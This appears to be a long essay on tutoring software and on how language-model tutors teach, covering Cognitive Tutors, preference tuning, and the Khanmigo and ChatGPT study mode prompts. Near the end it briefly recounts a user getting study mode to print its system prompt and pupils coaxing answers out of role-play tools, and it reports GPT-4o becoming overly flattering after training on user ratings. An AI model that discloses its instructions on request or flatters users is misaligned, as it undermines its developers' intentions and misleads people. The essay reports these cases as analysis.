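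Suppose a child wants a triangle and tells the turtle three times to go forward 100 steps and turn 60 degrees. The turtle draws half a hexagon. Logo doesn't correct the child, because the computer has done exactly what the child asked. The child has to work out, perhaps by walking the path, that the turtle must turn 120 degrees at each corner. Papert considered this kind of repair the most valuable part of the exercise. Logo is also the only system described here in which the learner normally chose what to make.

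Papert hoped that programming would improve children's thinking in general. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested this in 1984 and found that children who had spent a year with Logo planned a set of classroom chores no better than those who had not. A few years later David Klahr, whose ramp experiment favoured explanation over discovery, taught Logo pupils a step-by-step method for finding their mistakes. Those children got better at finding errors in written instructions away from the computer, so the skill could transfer, at least when someone taught it directly.

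### Correcting every step

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to test whether ACT, his detailed theory of skill, could be used to teach. The theory distinguishes facts, which people can learn by being told, from skills, which they learn only by doing. A skill consists of many small production rules, each linking a goal to an action. For instance, one rule links the goal of proving two triangles congruent to the action of trying to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) compared the production rule to the stimulus-response bond of older learning theories, so his theory did not break completely with behaviourism.

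*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes the software that came out of this. A Cognitive Tutor contains rules that can solve each problem in the ways a student might. While the student works, the program compares every step with the steps its rules allow. It does not comment on a correct step. If it recognises a mistake, it explains the error, and early versions made the student correct it before continuing.

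The tutor for the programming language LISP checked students' work almost symbol by symbol. In one exercise, students had to write a function that counted down from a given number. If a student started the counter at 1, the tutor pointed out that the starting value would differ each time and asked where the function would get it. After three errors of the same type, or two that it did not recognise, the tutor gave the student the correct next step with an explanation.

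This approach is close to explicit instruction because students get brief instruction and then a lot of guided practice, but the content could come from another tradition. *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City* describes an algebra tutor in which students used spreadsheets and graphs to investigate real-world situations, as experts in mathematics teaching had recommended. The method of guiding them came from ACT.

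Anderson and colleagues published eight design principles and said which had worked. Immediate feedback was the most controversial. Anderson's original theory implied that delaying a correction makes a rule harder to learn, but in his revised theory people learn from the finished solution, so the timing matters less. The group therefore wrote that the main theoretical justification for immediate feedback "no longer exists". They still favoured it because it saved students time and made their work easier for the program to interpret. They had also stopped trying to imitate a human tutor, because students seemed to do better when they presented the software as a tool.

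Their trials had mixed results. In an early LISP course, students with the tutor finished the exercises 30 per cent faster and scored 43 per cent higher on a test. The geometry tutor raised scores by 14 points out of 80 for pupils who had a computer to themselves, but pupils who shared one showed no statistically significant gain. An early algebra tutor made no difference. The group blamed this mainly on its screen layout, which looked so unlike algebra on paper.

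### When to help and when to wait

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on these tutors, named the problem that all the designers had faced. The "assistance dilemma" is the question of when to give learners information and when to withhold it. An explanation can save a learner from a long and useless search, but it can also remove the need for the thinking that the exercise was meant to produce. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the research centre where they worked, calls this "a central battleground of the education wars". It proposes finding the best amount of help for a given goal and state of knowledge, instead of asking which side is right.

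VanLehn et al. describe an older study in which children assembling a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave just enough help for them to take the next step. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which the researchers called disastrous.

Cognitive Tutors dealt with the dilemma by arranging hints in order and letting the pupil ask for the next one. Sale and Muldner, in *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, reproduce a sequence from the geometry tutor, for a pupil who needs the radius of a circle and already has its diameter:

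1. The first hint names the goal, which is to enter the radius of circle A.
2. The next asks how the pupil could get the radius from the diameter.
3. The third states the rule that the radius is half the diameter.
4. The last gives the answer, 46.5.

In theory, pupils stop asking for hints once they have enough help, but many clicked straight through to the last hint without reading the others and copied the answer. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, pupils misused the hints in 36 per cent of their actions in one geometry unit, or 14 per cent if a burst of rapid clicks counts as one action.

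Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 in 2004 and recorded what they did in 20-second periods. They saw 24 per cent of the pupils "gaming the system" at least once, either by rushing through hints or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until something worked. The eight who did it most averaged 44 per cent on the final test, compared with 78 per cent for those who never did it. The heavy gamers had also known less at the start. Pupils who began with similarly low scores but never gamed averaged 68 per cent, though with only eight heavy gamers that gap could be chance. Gaming may harm learning, or pupils may game because they are already lost.

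Removing the last hint would stop the copying, but some pupils may learn from that hint. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of pupils' clicks to identify those who paused to think about the answer they had just seen. Pausing was associated with larger learning gains, which makes sense if those pupils were treating the last hint as a worked example. Sale and Muldner gave some undergraduates algebra hints that stated the next line and gave others only general hints, and the two groups learned about the same amount. In the group with general hints, students who asked for more of them tended to learn more. The analysis included only 47 students, too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups.

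### Bloom's two sigma

Much of the ambition behind tutoring software comes from a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above the average pupil in an ordinary class. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* explains that this would put an average pupil in the top two per cent, and criticises the claim.

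The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Children studied a unit on probability or map-making for about three weeks and then took a test on it. The tutored children also followed a mastery rule, with regular tests and extra teaching on whatever they had missed. Other children had mastery learning in a class of about 30 and gained about one standard deviation. The tutored children had to score 90 per cent before moving on and the mastery class only 80, so some of the difference between the two groups may be due to the stricter rule.

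Bloom thought personal tutors were too expensive for most societies and wanted teachers to find group methods that worked as well. But software developers treated his result as a target. In their chapter *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson cite Bloom's figure and reason that a system with even half the effect of a human tutor would be worth a great deal. Nearly forty years after Bloom's paper, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, used the two-sigma result to introduce Khanmigo to a TED audience.

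Later reviews found much smaller effects. In 2011, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn compared types of tutoring with no tutoring. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives his average effects as 0.79 standard deviations for human tutors, 0.76 for software that responds to each step of a solution, and 0.31 for software that checks only the final answer. In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn (2011) called this pattern an interaction plateau, because help with individual steps brought a large gain and finer-grained conversation added almost nothing. The step-by-step software nearly matched the human tutors in these studies, but both had less than half the two-sigma effect Bloom reported.

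Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching in 50 evaluations, enough to lift an average pupil to the 75th percentile. The average gain was about 0.7 on tests that researchers or teachers had written for the purpose, but only about 0.1 on standardised tests. In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems*, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper combined 26 reports on school mathematics and found an average effect below 0.1. Most of these reports compared the systems with regular classroom teaching.

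In a trial published in 2014, John Pane and colleagues tested the best-known of these systems, Cognitive Tutor Algebra, in ordinary schools. They randomly assigned 147 schools in seven American states either to keep their usual algebra course or to adopt the Cognitive Tutor course, which combined the software with a textbook and lessons from a teacher. The course did not improve scores in the first year. In the second, high-school pupils scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher, equivalent to moving a pupil from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too uncertain to count as a finding. Anderson and colleagues had noticed nearly twenty years earlier that teachers needed about a year to get comfortable with a tutor before their pupils gained from it.

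Anderson's group distrusted comparisons in standard deviations because the figure depends on how the test was built and how varied the students are. They preferred to measure how long students took to reach a fixed standard. Nearly all of these numbers come from comparing software with ordinary lessons or no tutoring, so they can't show whether Anderson's immediate corrections teach better than Collins's counterexamples.

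### Rules that people could read

Teachers and pupils had little say in any of these designs, but the designers wrote down what each machine would do after a mistake, and usually why. A critic could object to Suppes's program giving the answer after the second error, or to Anderson's tutor stepping in at the third, and propose a different number. When Anderson's theory changed, his group could identify the principle it no longer justified.

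The same explicitness made the systems expensive and narrow, since they could respond well only to what their designers had foreseen. Tutors that run on language models are much less limited in this way. Vanacore and colleagues observe that these tutors tend to rely on the model's default behaviour and a system prompt, so there is no list of rules to look up when a pupil makes the same mistake for the third time.

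## How does a chatbot teach when nobody has told it how to?

Language models from different companies tend to respond in similar ways to a pupil who is stuck, even without teaching instructions. They explain a lot, break the work into small steps and move quickly towards the answer. Perhaps nobody chose this way of teaching. It could come from the text the models learned to predict, from the instruction tuning that turned them into assistants, or from both.

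### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A model that hasn't been tuned, called a base model, only continues text. Given "I'm stuck on 3x + 5 = 20", it might continue with a tutor's reply or with the next question on the same homework sheet.

Tuning usually starts with example answers. People or other models write replies to many requests, and developers train the base model to predict those replies. The model picks up the manner of the replies along with their content. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes training Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on answers alone. In head-to-head comparisons with a version trained on both requests and answers, this model won 43 per cent of the time, while the untuned base model won 2 per cent.

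A model tuned on example answers that get straight to the point will probably do the same, even if none of the examples mentions teaching. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 12 per cent of the samples in UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, contain any question from the assistant.

Next come comparisons. A rater looks at two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

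P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a bigger gap brings the higher-scoring reply's probability of winning closer to 1.

The last step is optimisation. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without a brake, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best balance between reward and penalty is:

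tuned probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began and the less the scores influence it. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they are designed to strike the same balance.

### An invented case

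Suppose a model can answer a stuck pupil only with the full solution or with a guiding question, and raters prefer the full solution 75 per cent of the time. (The numbers in this example are made up.) Those are odds of 3 to 1, so the gap between the two answers' scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Suppose also that the starting model gives each reply half the time, and that β is 0.5. After tuning, the odds of the full solution are exp(ln 3 / 0.5), which is 3 squared, or 9 to 1. Pupils now get the guiding question only 10 per cent of the time, although raters chose it in a quarter of their comparisons. If β were 0.25, the odds would be 81 to 1, and pupils would get the question just over 1 per cent of the time.

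The starting model matters too. If it had given the full solution only 20 per cent of the time, the same tuning with β at 0.5 would have raised that to 69 per cent. If it had started at 90 per cent and the raters had no preference, it would have stayed at 90. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether its tendency to give full solutions came from the raters or the original text.

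Real tuning is more complicated than this. Scores depend on context, so raters who usually prefer the full solution might choose the question when the pupil has asked for a hint. The benefit of a good question may also appear only two turns later, when the pupil solves the equation, and a rater comparing single replies never sees that. Shaikh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers were optimising models for single exchanges. The raters' instructions matter too. If raters were told to choose the reply that would help the pupil most in next week's test, instead of the more helpful reply, the 75 per cent could become 25.

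### What models do by default

The most detailed test of default tutoring is TutorMoments, from *When Help is Unhelpful* by Zhang, Ross and colleagues. They started from 462 transcripts of one-to-one online tutoring, nearly all in maths, with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced maths teachers annotated 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor decided, or should have decided, how much help to give. Sometimes the child needed support, and at other times the child was ready for something harder, such as explaining a correct answer or doing the next problem alone. The paper calls asking for this harder work "pushing for rigour".

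They then replayed 520 of these moments, half of each kind, with a language model as the tutor. The model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the tutor's next three turns, while another model played the child. In the plain version of the tutor's prompt, the only advice on how to teach was "Use everything you know about what makes great tutoring."

With this prompt, the seven models pushed for rigour without helping too much in only 2 to 22 per cent of the moments that called for rigour. They gave more help than the child needed in 40 to 83 per cent of all moments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the most over-helpful, and its mix of actions was almost the same whether the child was struggling or doing well.

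Guiding questions made up 16 to 23 per cent of the models' actions, compared with 10 per cent for the human tutors in the transcripts. But this category includes leading questions like "What is 20 minus 5?", which leave the child little to work out.

These scores are approximate. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the seven tutors. When Zhang and colleagues checked the model against teachers' notes on other transcripts, it found only about 55 per cent of the pushes for rigour that the teachers had recorded, so the true rates may be higher. The teachers also often disagreed about what teaching was needed at a given moment.

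Students who use a general chatbot for coursework seem to get even more direct help. In the university course that Lee and colleagues studied, more than half the replies were complete solutions. Even the replies to conceptual questions averaged 3.38 on a scale where 3 is an explanation and 4 is a complete solution, so at least 38 per cent of them must have been labelled as complete solutions.

Students most often asked the chatbot to write something else after it gave a complete solution, and most often asked a conceptual question after it gave an explanation. The replies may have caused this difference, or students who wanted to understand the material may have asked for explanations in the first place. Students' average level of help barely improved predictions of their exam scores, but nearly all of them had received a lot of help, so there was little variation to study.

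Two other comparisons put models and people in the same situation. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared how seven models, expert tutors and, for some of the dialogues, a novice replied to pupils' mistakes in 296 maths dialogues. The models generally pressed pupils less than the experts did to explain their reasoning or check their accuracy, and their replies were longer and more polite. Human annotators judged whether each reply found the mistake and gave useful guidance, and the best models still came close to the experts. Replies that pressed the pupil tended to be rated higher, and very polite ones lower.

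*Insights on the Pedagogical Abilities of AI-Powered Tutors in Math Dialogues* (Parra, Corica and Godoy, 2026), which studies the same collection, notes that the prompt gave these models a small push towards teaching by telling them to act as expert tutors. Such a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will hold back the answer. The paper also cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT, playing the teacher, revealed the solution in 66 per cent of cases.

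The other comparison used CIMA, a collection of exercises in which crowd workers taught Italian prepositions to English speakers. In *Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors*, Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas (2025) had three models reply to the same students. Hints made up about 45 per cent of the tutors' actions for both models and people. Questions made up 21.5 per cent of the human tutors' actions but only about 7 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which corrected students more. The third model, Llama 3.1, was closer to the human balance. People usually took one action per reply, while the models often combined two, such as a correction and a hint.

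The prompt probably explains why hints were so common here when they were so rare in Lee and colleagues' study. It told the models that they were language tutors and listed five possible actions: question, hint, correction, confirmation and other. Explaining and solving were not on the list, so the 45 per cent is weak evidence about what the models would have done without these instructions.

### Did tuning cause it?

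Many researchers think the way chatbots are trained leads them to give students too much of the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that leading models default to helpfulness at the expense of what learners need. Adak and colleagues write that a model trained to be correct will usually give the student the full answer. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives optimisation for general helpfulness as the reason models reveal solutions too early. The mathematics of tuning shows how this could happen, but none of the comparisons above can confirm it, because they tested finished assistants and not the same models before tuning.

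The best evidence comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who tuned a model themselves. They were interested in how people make sure they understand each other in conversation, by asking clarifying and follow-up questions and acknowledging what the other person has said. They tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example answers and then on preferences, saving copies along the way. Each copy wrote the helper's next turn at many points in real emotional-support conversations.

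Training on example answers did not consistently change how closely the model matched the human helpers in when it did these things. Preference tuning made the match steadily worse for all three. In a set of Llama models that other researchers had tuned on human feedback, agreement with the helpers was about 40 per cent lower after that tuning.

Shaikh and colleagues also found a likely reason. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. This resembles the invented case, but the preference is much weaker. The rejected answers may have been worse in other ways, so the counts don't prove that raters disliked the questions.

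This experiment is good evidence that tuning caused the change, because the copies differed only in how much tuning they had received. It is less clear how much the result explains about tutoring, because the conversations were not lessons and the models are old and small. Follow-up questions also fell only modestly, from 20 to 16 per cent of Mistral's turns, while acknowledgements became more common. Shaikh and colleagues did study English lessons, but only with a finished model, GPT-3.5. It asked follow-up questions about as often as the human teachers did, but asked for clarification in 0.6 per cent of turns, compared with the teachers' 3.8 per cent.

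Tuning a model on example answers can also change how it teaches. In an experiment in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025), training the small model Qwen3-8B only on final answers made it worse at guiding learners, while including the reasoning behind the answers generally made it better. This doesn't show that tuning produced the teaching style of any particular commercial chatbot.

The main rival explanation is that models learn how to teach from the text they are trained on before tuning. The models tested in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) exaggerated what was already common in human teaching. The paper compared maths problems written by six models with 1,477 from a well-regarded school curriculum. About 49 per cent of the human-written problems asked pupils to compute something, against 81 per cent of the models', and the models wrote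 almost none that asked pupils to analyse someone's reasoning. In feedback on essays, direct corrections appeared in 25 per cent of teachers' comments and 56 per cent of the models'.

This fits the training-text and tuning explanations equally well. If raters tend to prefer familiar replies, tuning will make common replies even more common, as in the invented case. Tan and colleagues studied materials and written feedback, so their results may not carry over to conversation.

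Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, argue more directly that much of the problem comes from the internet text that models share as training data, which contains hardly any real classroom talk. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, and the models agreed with one another more than with trained human observers. When they compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the error.

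That is plausible, but developers also tune their models in similar ways, which could produce shared errors too. The other 85 per cent of the error includes differences between lessons and random noise, so it can't all come from the training text. A model that judges lessons badly will not necessarily teach in the same way.

The results for human tutors in TutorMoments are further evidence against blaming tuning alone. These tutors pushed for rigour in 18 per cent of the moments that called for it and over-helped in about half of all moments, much like the models with the plain prompt. The sample is unflattering, since the tutors were volunteers and college students and the teachers had specifically looked for ineffective moments. Still, tuning on ratings of chatbot answers can't explain how these people taught. Inexperienced tutors may simply tend to help too much, and models could have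 learned this from people.

Prompts can also change how a model teaches. When Zhang and colleagues explained the trade-off between support and challenge in a longer prompt, GPT-5.5's score for rigour rose from 5 to 53 per cent with no retraining. A prompt may change how often a model does something more easily than when it does it. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations, and the share of its turns containing one rose from 11 to 42 per cent. The human helpers' share was 28 per cent, and the timing of the model's questions still matched theirs poorly.

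A direct test would run one model through the TutorMoments replays before tuning, after training on example answers, and again after preference tuning. There seems to be no published study of this kind. The test would be awkward to run because a base model doesn't reliably play the tutor, but a base model can continue a transcript, and TutorMoments consists of transcripts.

### Asking models what they believe

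Researchers could also survey models about teaching, as they survey teachers, but they have done little of this so far. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.1 based on an instrument that 23 experts helped to develop. The model's 102,960 choices between pairs of options were almost perfectly consistent: if it preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. So it has stable preferences about education, at least in its test answers, but consistency alone doesn't show whether they came from tuning.

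*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises an earlier test of six OpenAI models on 14 psychological and educational scales. The summary highlights the models' high scores on personality traits such as narcissism, which are of little use for predicting whether the models would explain first or ask a question.

Surveys may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they show in open conversation. Teachers' stated beliefs can differ from their practice too. In an international OECD survey, 93 per cent agreed that students should think of their own solutions to practical problems before the teacher shows them one, but the same teachers reported using passive methods, such as presenting a summary of recent work, more often than active ones.

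### Who chose?

Any teaching style the chatbot picked up from its original training text came from people who wrote textbooks, solutions and forum posts and were not designing a tutor. The developers chose to train on that text, but probably not for its teaching methods. Three groups of people had more direct influence on any style that came from tuning.

The people who write the rating guidelines, usually at the AI company, decide what counts as a better reply. In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's account of tuning its Gemini model for education, raters judged how closely each reply followed the teaching instructions at the start of the conversation. By that criterion, a full solution would score badly whenever the instructions forbade it, even if the rater liked it.

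The raters then apply the guidelines, relying on their own tastes where the guidelines don't cover something. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people without expertise in a subject may still agree on what makes a single answer good, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. These criteria favour replies that deal with the request immediately. A guiding question can look like a failure to answer, especially to a rater who already knows algebra. Sometimes the rater is a language model. The preferences that Shaikh and colleagues used to tune Mistral came from another model, whose developers and raters had influenced which answers it rated higher.

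Users can also affect how a chatbot teaches without knowing it. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. A pupil with homework due in five minutes has a good reason to give a complete solution a thumbs-up. The rating records that the pupil was satisfied at the time, but a test of whether they learned anything may be weeks away.

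## Why do most AI tutors ask questions and withhold answers?

A chatbot with no teaching instructions tends to explain at length and reach the answer quickly. Most chatbots that companies offer for learning ask questions and withhold the answer because someone wrote a system prompt telling them to. Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in March 2023, was among the first, and its makers have described several times how they chose its teaching style.

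### A rule from Khan Academy and a style from OpenAI

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI invited Sal Khan to look at a new model, which it later released as GPT-4. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, joined the call and explained in AI for Education's webinar *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* why OpenAI had come to them. She said Bill Gates had told the company not to come back until its model could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, and Khan Academy had a large stock of biology questions to test it on.

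The model answered questions well and explained its answers, but Khan and DiCerbo wanted a tool that would help students get to the answers themselves. DiCerbo said they told OpenAI this within a couple of hours. OpenAI's staff responded by teaching them how to write prompts, and three sentences were enough to change how the model behaved. *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (Hess, 2025) quotes DiCerbo's version of those sentences, which begins "You are a Socratic tutor. I am a student." The rest told the model to lead the student to the answers without giving them.

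These are recollections from years later, and they differ slightly. DiCerbo didn't mention Socrates when she told the podcast CRAFTED that OpenAI had simply advised adding "help me find it myself" to a question. She also said she first saw the model in September 2022, while Khan, in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, gives August. Both dates are before ChatGPT's release that November. DiCerbo's accounts agree that Khan Academy asked for a tutor that wouldn't give answers and that OpenAI supplied the wording. The Socratic label probably came from OpenAI too. None of the accounts mentions anyone comparing Socratic questioning with another way of teaching.

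OpenAI used a Socratic tutor again when it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day Khan Academy announced Khanmigo. The tutor was one of the launch page's examples of steerability, which is how readily a model adopts a style set by a developer. AIwire's *GPT-4 Has Arrived* (2023) reproduced the system prompt the next day. In it, OpenAI told the model never to give the student the answer, and to "ask just the right question to help them learn to think for themselves". The demonstration was a lesson on linear equations, according to Campus Morning Mail's *What ChatGPT can do now*.

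A tutor that withholds answers demonstrates steerability well. Chatbots usually give answers, and anyone can see whether the instruction to withhold them has worked without checking whether the student learned anything.

Khan Academy used almost the same sentence in Khanmigo Lite, a reduced version of its tutor that people could use inside ChatGPT. *Tutor Me Prompt*, an unofficial and undated copy of the instructions, has the phrase about the right question nearly word for word. The two organisations had worked together for about six months before the launch, so either could have written it first. The prompt leaves the model to choose the next question, a choice for which Allan Collins had needed about two dozen rules in a Socratic tutor.

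### Cheating, and a belief about learning

Khan has spoken openly about his worry that students would use AI to cheat. He recalled that his team realised they could do so "that first weekend we had access" to the model (Sternlicht, 2023, *Khan Academy’s founder says AI ‘coaches’ will soon submit essays to teachers*). In the month of the launch, he said that AI should be "a tool for real learning and not for cheating" (Piedmont Exedra, 2023, *AI in school*). Freethink's *Sal Khan wants to give every student on Earth a personal AI* presents the Socratic design as Khan Academy's solution to this problem.

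Schools were also worried by the time Khanmigo came out. New York City had banned ChatGPT from its schools in January 2023. This worry helps explain why a tutor that refused to do homework would appeal to schools. The ban can't have prompted the rule against giving answers, though, because Khan Academy had asked for that rule before ChatGPT was released to the public.

The other motive on record is a belief about how people learn. In *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, Khan announced Khanmigo as a "virtual Socrates" that would encourage productive struggle, and wrote, "Nobody learns anything by being given the answer." Two years later Leah Belsky, who runs OpenAI's education business, introduced ChatGPT's tutoring mode by telling reporters, "Learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*).

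The worked-example experiments showed that Khan's sentence, taken literally, is wrong. He may have meant only that copying an answer into homework teaches very little, which few people would dispute.

Preventing cheating and making pupils think also call for different rules. To prevent cheating, a tutor only has to withhold the solution to the problem the teacher set. It could still explain the method or work through a similar problem in full. To make pupils think, it has to get them to use what they are told, and it might sometimes do that best by showing a full solution and asking why the third line follows from the second. Banning all answers prevents cheating fairly well but is a crude way to make pupils think.

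Asking questions and withholding answers is hardest on beginners. When a tutor asks which part of 3x + 5 = 20 to undo first, the pupil must already know that undoing operations solves the equation. A pupil who doesn't know this has nothing to reason with and is left to search aimlessly, as Kirschner and colleagues warned.

Khan Academy's best reply is that Khanmigo was meant to be only part of a lesson, used alongside videos and practice exercises. *What ChatGPT Could Mean for Tutoring* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that in its first months most teachers used it in class, where they could step in. For a pupil who has understood the video, the tutor's questions are guided practice, which any supporter of explicit instruction would want. But the pupils most likely to ask for help are the ones who didn't understand it. In 2023, Khanmigo had access to a record of the skills a pupil had mastered on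 the site, but DiCerbo told Schwartz that it was "shaky at best" at finding the earlier gap that was causing the trouble.

When a pupil gets stuck on one of Khan Academy's own exercises, the system sends the model the answer and all the hints for that exercise to keep the model accurate. DiCerbo explained in the AI for Education webinar that the hints for procedural maths problems amount to a worked example. A cognitive load theorist would show that example to a beginner, but the tutor has instructions not to give it away.

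The decision to withhold answers took a couple of hours, so it can only have drawn on what DiCerbo and Khan already believed. DiCerbo has a doctorate in educational psychology and had spent about 20 years designing and studying educational technology before she made the request to OpenAI. She says that Khanmigo's tutoring draws on decades of research into human tutors, including when they probe, summarise or correct. But she and Khan used research more systematically only later, when they were refining a tutor that already withheld answers.

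### Keeping a model to its instructions

Three sentences were not enough. A model can respond differently each time to the same prompt, so DiCerbo's team had to run every version many times and check the results. Early models also needed forceful instructions, so the team wrote them in capital letters. Khan once told the model that "the fate of the world depends on you not giving the answer", which helped. When the prompts got too long, the model ignored parts of them at random, so the team split them into shorter ones.

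Pupils used Khan Academy's feature for chatting with historical figures to ask Pythagoras to do their maths homework. Others tried to get answers from a story-writing tool. The team had to rewrite the prompts across the whole site to make the model more resistant to such requests.

The Khanmigo Lite prompt describes a less obvious failure. In its example, a pupil brings the equation 2x = 4 and answers the tutor's first question with "I don't know". The tutor suggests dividing both sides by 2 and asks what that gives. The pupil says "I don't know" again, and the tutor says that x = 2 and congratulates them. No single reply seems to break the rules, but the pupil has done nothing, and Khan Academy told the model that it wanted to avoid this. If a pupil asks for help three or more times in a row without making an effort, the prompt tells the tutor to stop giving hints, ask which part is unclear,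 and "BE FIRM ABOUT THIS".

At a similar point, Anderson's LISP tutor did the opposite and gave the student the correct next step after three errors of the same type. The difference makes sense if the students who kept making errors were trying and the pupils who keep saying "I don't know" are not. DiCerbo told Hess that she sees many chats in which pupils answer "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK", which she took as a sign that they weren't making an effort. But some of them may really not have known, and she also said that some students can't recognise what they need help with or turn it into a question. In a transcript, a pupil who won't try can look just like one who doesn't know where to begin, and a firm tutor will treat them the same.

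The prompt does let the model help such a pupil by teaching them how to answer a problem, as long as it uses an example and "never the actual problem they ask you about". A tutor in the explicit style would start the same way, with a worked example on a similar equation. This rule prevents cheating without banning explanation. But it takes up only a couple of sentences in a long prompt that repeatedly emphasizes questions and firmness, so it is unclear how often the model used worked examples.

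### What OpenAI told study mode to do

General chatbots got their tutoring modes later. Anthropic released a learning mode for its chatbot, Claude, in April 2025, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. OpenAI followed with study mode on 29 July. Langreo wrote that users at the time could already prompt Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to guide them through a problem. Both companies have since added dedicated modes, Google's Guided Learning and Microsoft's Study and Learn.

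OpenAI had a particular reason to act, because ChatGPT was the product teachers complained about. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team has accepted that students can use the standard version as an "answer machine".

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes the mode as a system prompt the company wrote "in collaboration with teachers, scientists, and pedagogy experts", but doesn't name any of them. It lists five behaviours the prompt should produce: active participation, managing cognitive load, reflection on one's own learning, curiosity and useful feedback. OpenAI says these rest on "longstanding research in learning science" but cites none of it. The only people quoted are three college students and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media and technology for families. Torney praises the feature,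 but nothing suggests he helped write it. OpenAI also said it would work with Stanford researchers to study how AI tools affect learning, so at least some of the research was to come after the launch.

On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison asked study mode to print its system prompt. He got the same text with several approaches, so he concluded that it was genuine and published a long extract (Willison, 2025, in *OpenAI*). The prompt's main instructions draw on different philosophies.

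| Instruction | What it serves |
|---|---|
| "Get to know the user" by asking about their goals and school grade | Learner autonomy, because the user can set the goal |
| "Build on existing knowledge" | Constructivism, although explicit instruction also starts by checking what pupils know |
| "Guide users, don't just give answers" | Constructivism: the user "discovers the answer for themselves", though in the small steps that explicit instruction recommends |
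| "Check and reinforce" | Explicit instruction, with a hint of mastery learning but no standard that the user must reach |
| "Vary the rhythm" | A mixture: explanations and practice rounds, but also roleplay and having the user teach the model |
| "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM" | Preventing cheating |
| "always know the next step" | Explicit instruction, because the tutor controls the order |

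Each of these is sensible on its own, and most good teachers do all of them at some point. But the prompt mixes them, and the extract has no rule for when the model should explain and when it should ask. Sweller's and De Jong's groups still disagree on that question, and OpenAI has left it to the model's habits. The extract also doesn't tell the model to give less help as the user improves.

The one clear priority is the instruction in capitals, which begins "Above all" and forbids answering homework questions. OpenAI's public list of five behaviours has no equivalent. The instruction is closer to a school's rules on honest work than to a theory of learning, and it limits the autonomy that students seem to get when study mode asks about their goals. If a student wants to finish an assignment in five minutes, study mode should refuse to go along with that, though the student can then switch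 it off.

"Managing cognitive load" is an odd item on OpenAI's list. The term comes from Sweller's theory, which favours worked examples for beginners, but the closest the extract comes to managing load is small steps and short replies. OpenAI shares the concern of Sweller's side in the old dispute but takes much of its remedy from the other side.

Study mode is supposed to give hints, check answers and explain, which would make it assisted discovery, the kind that did well in Alfieri and colleagues' meta-analysis. But it only counts as assisted if the model gives the right help at the right moment, and that depends much more on the model than on the prompt.

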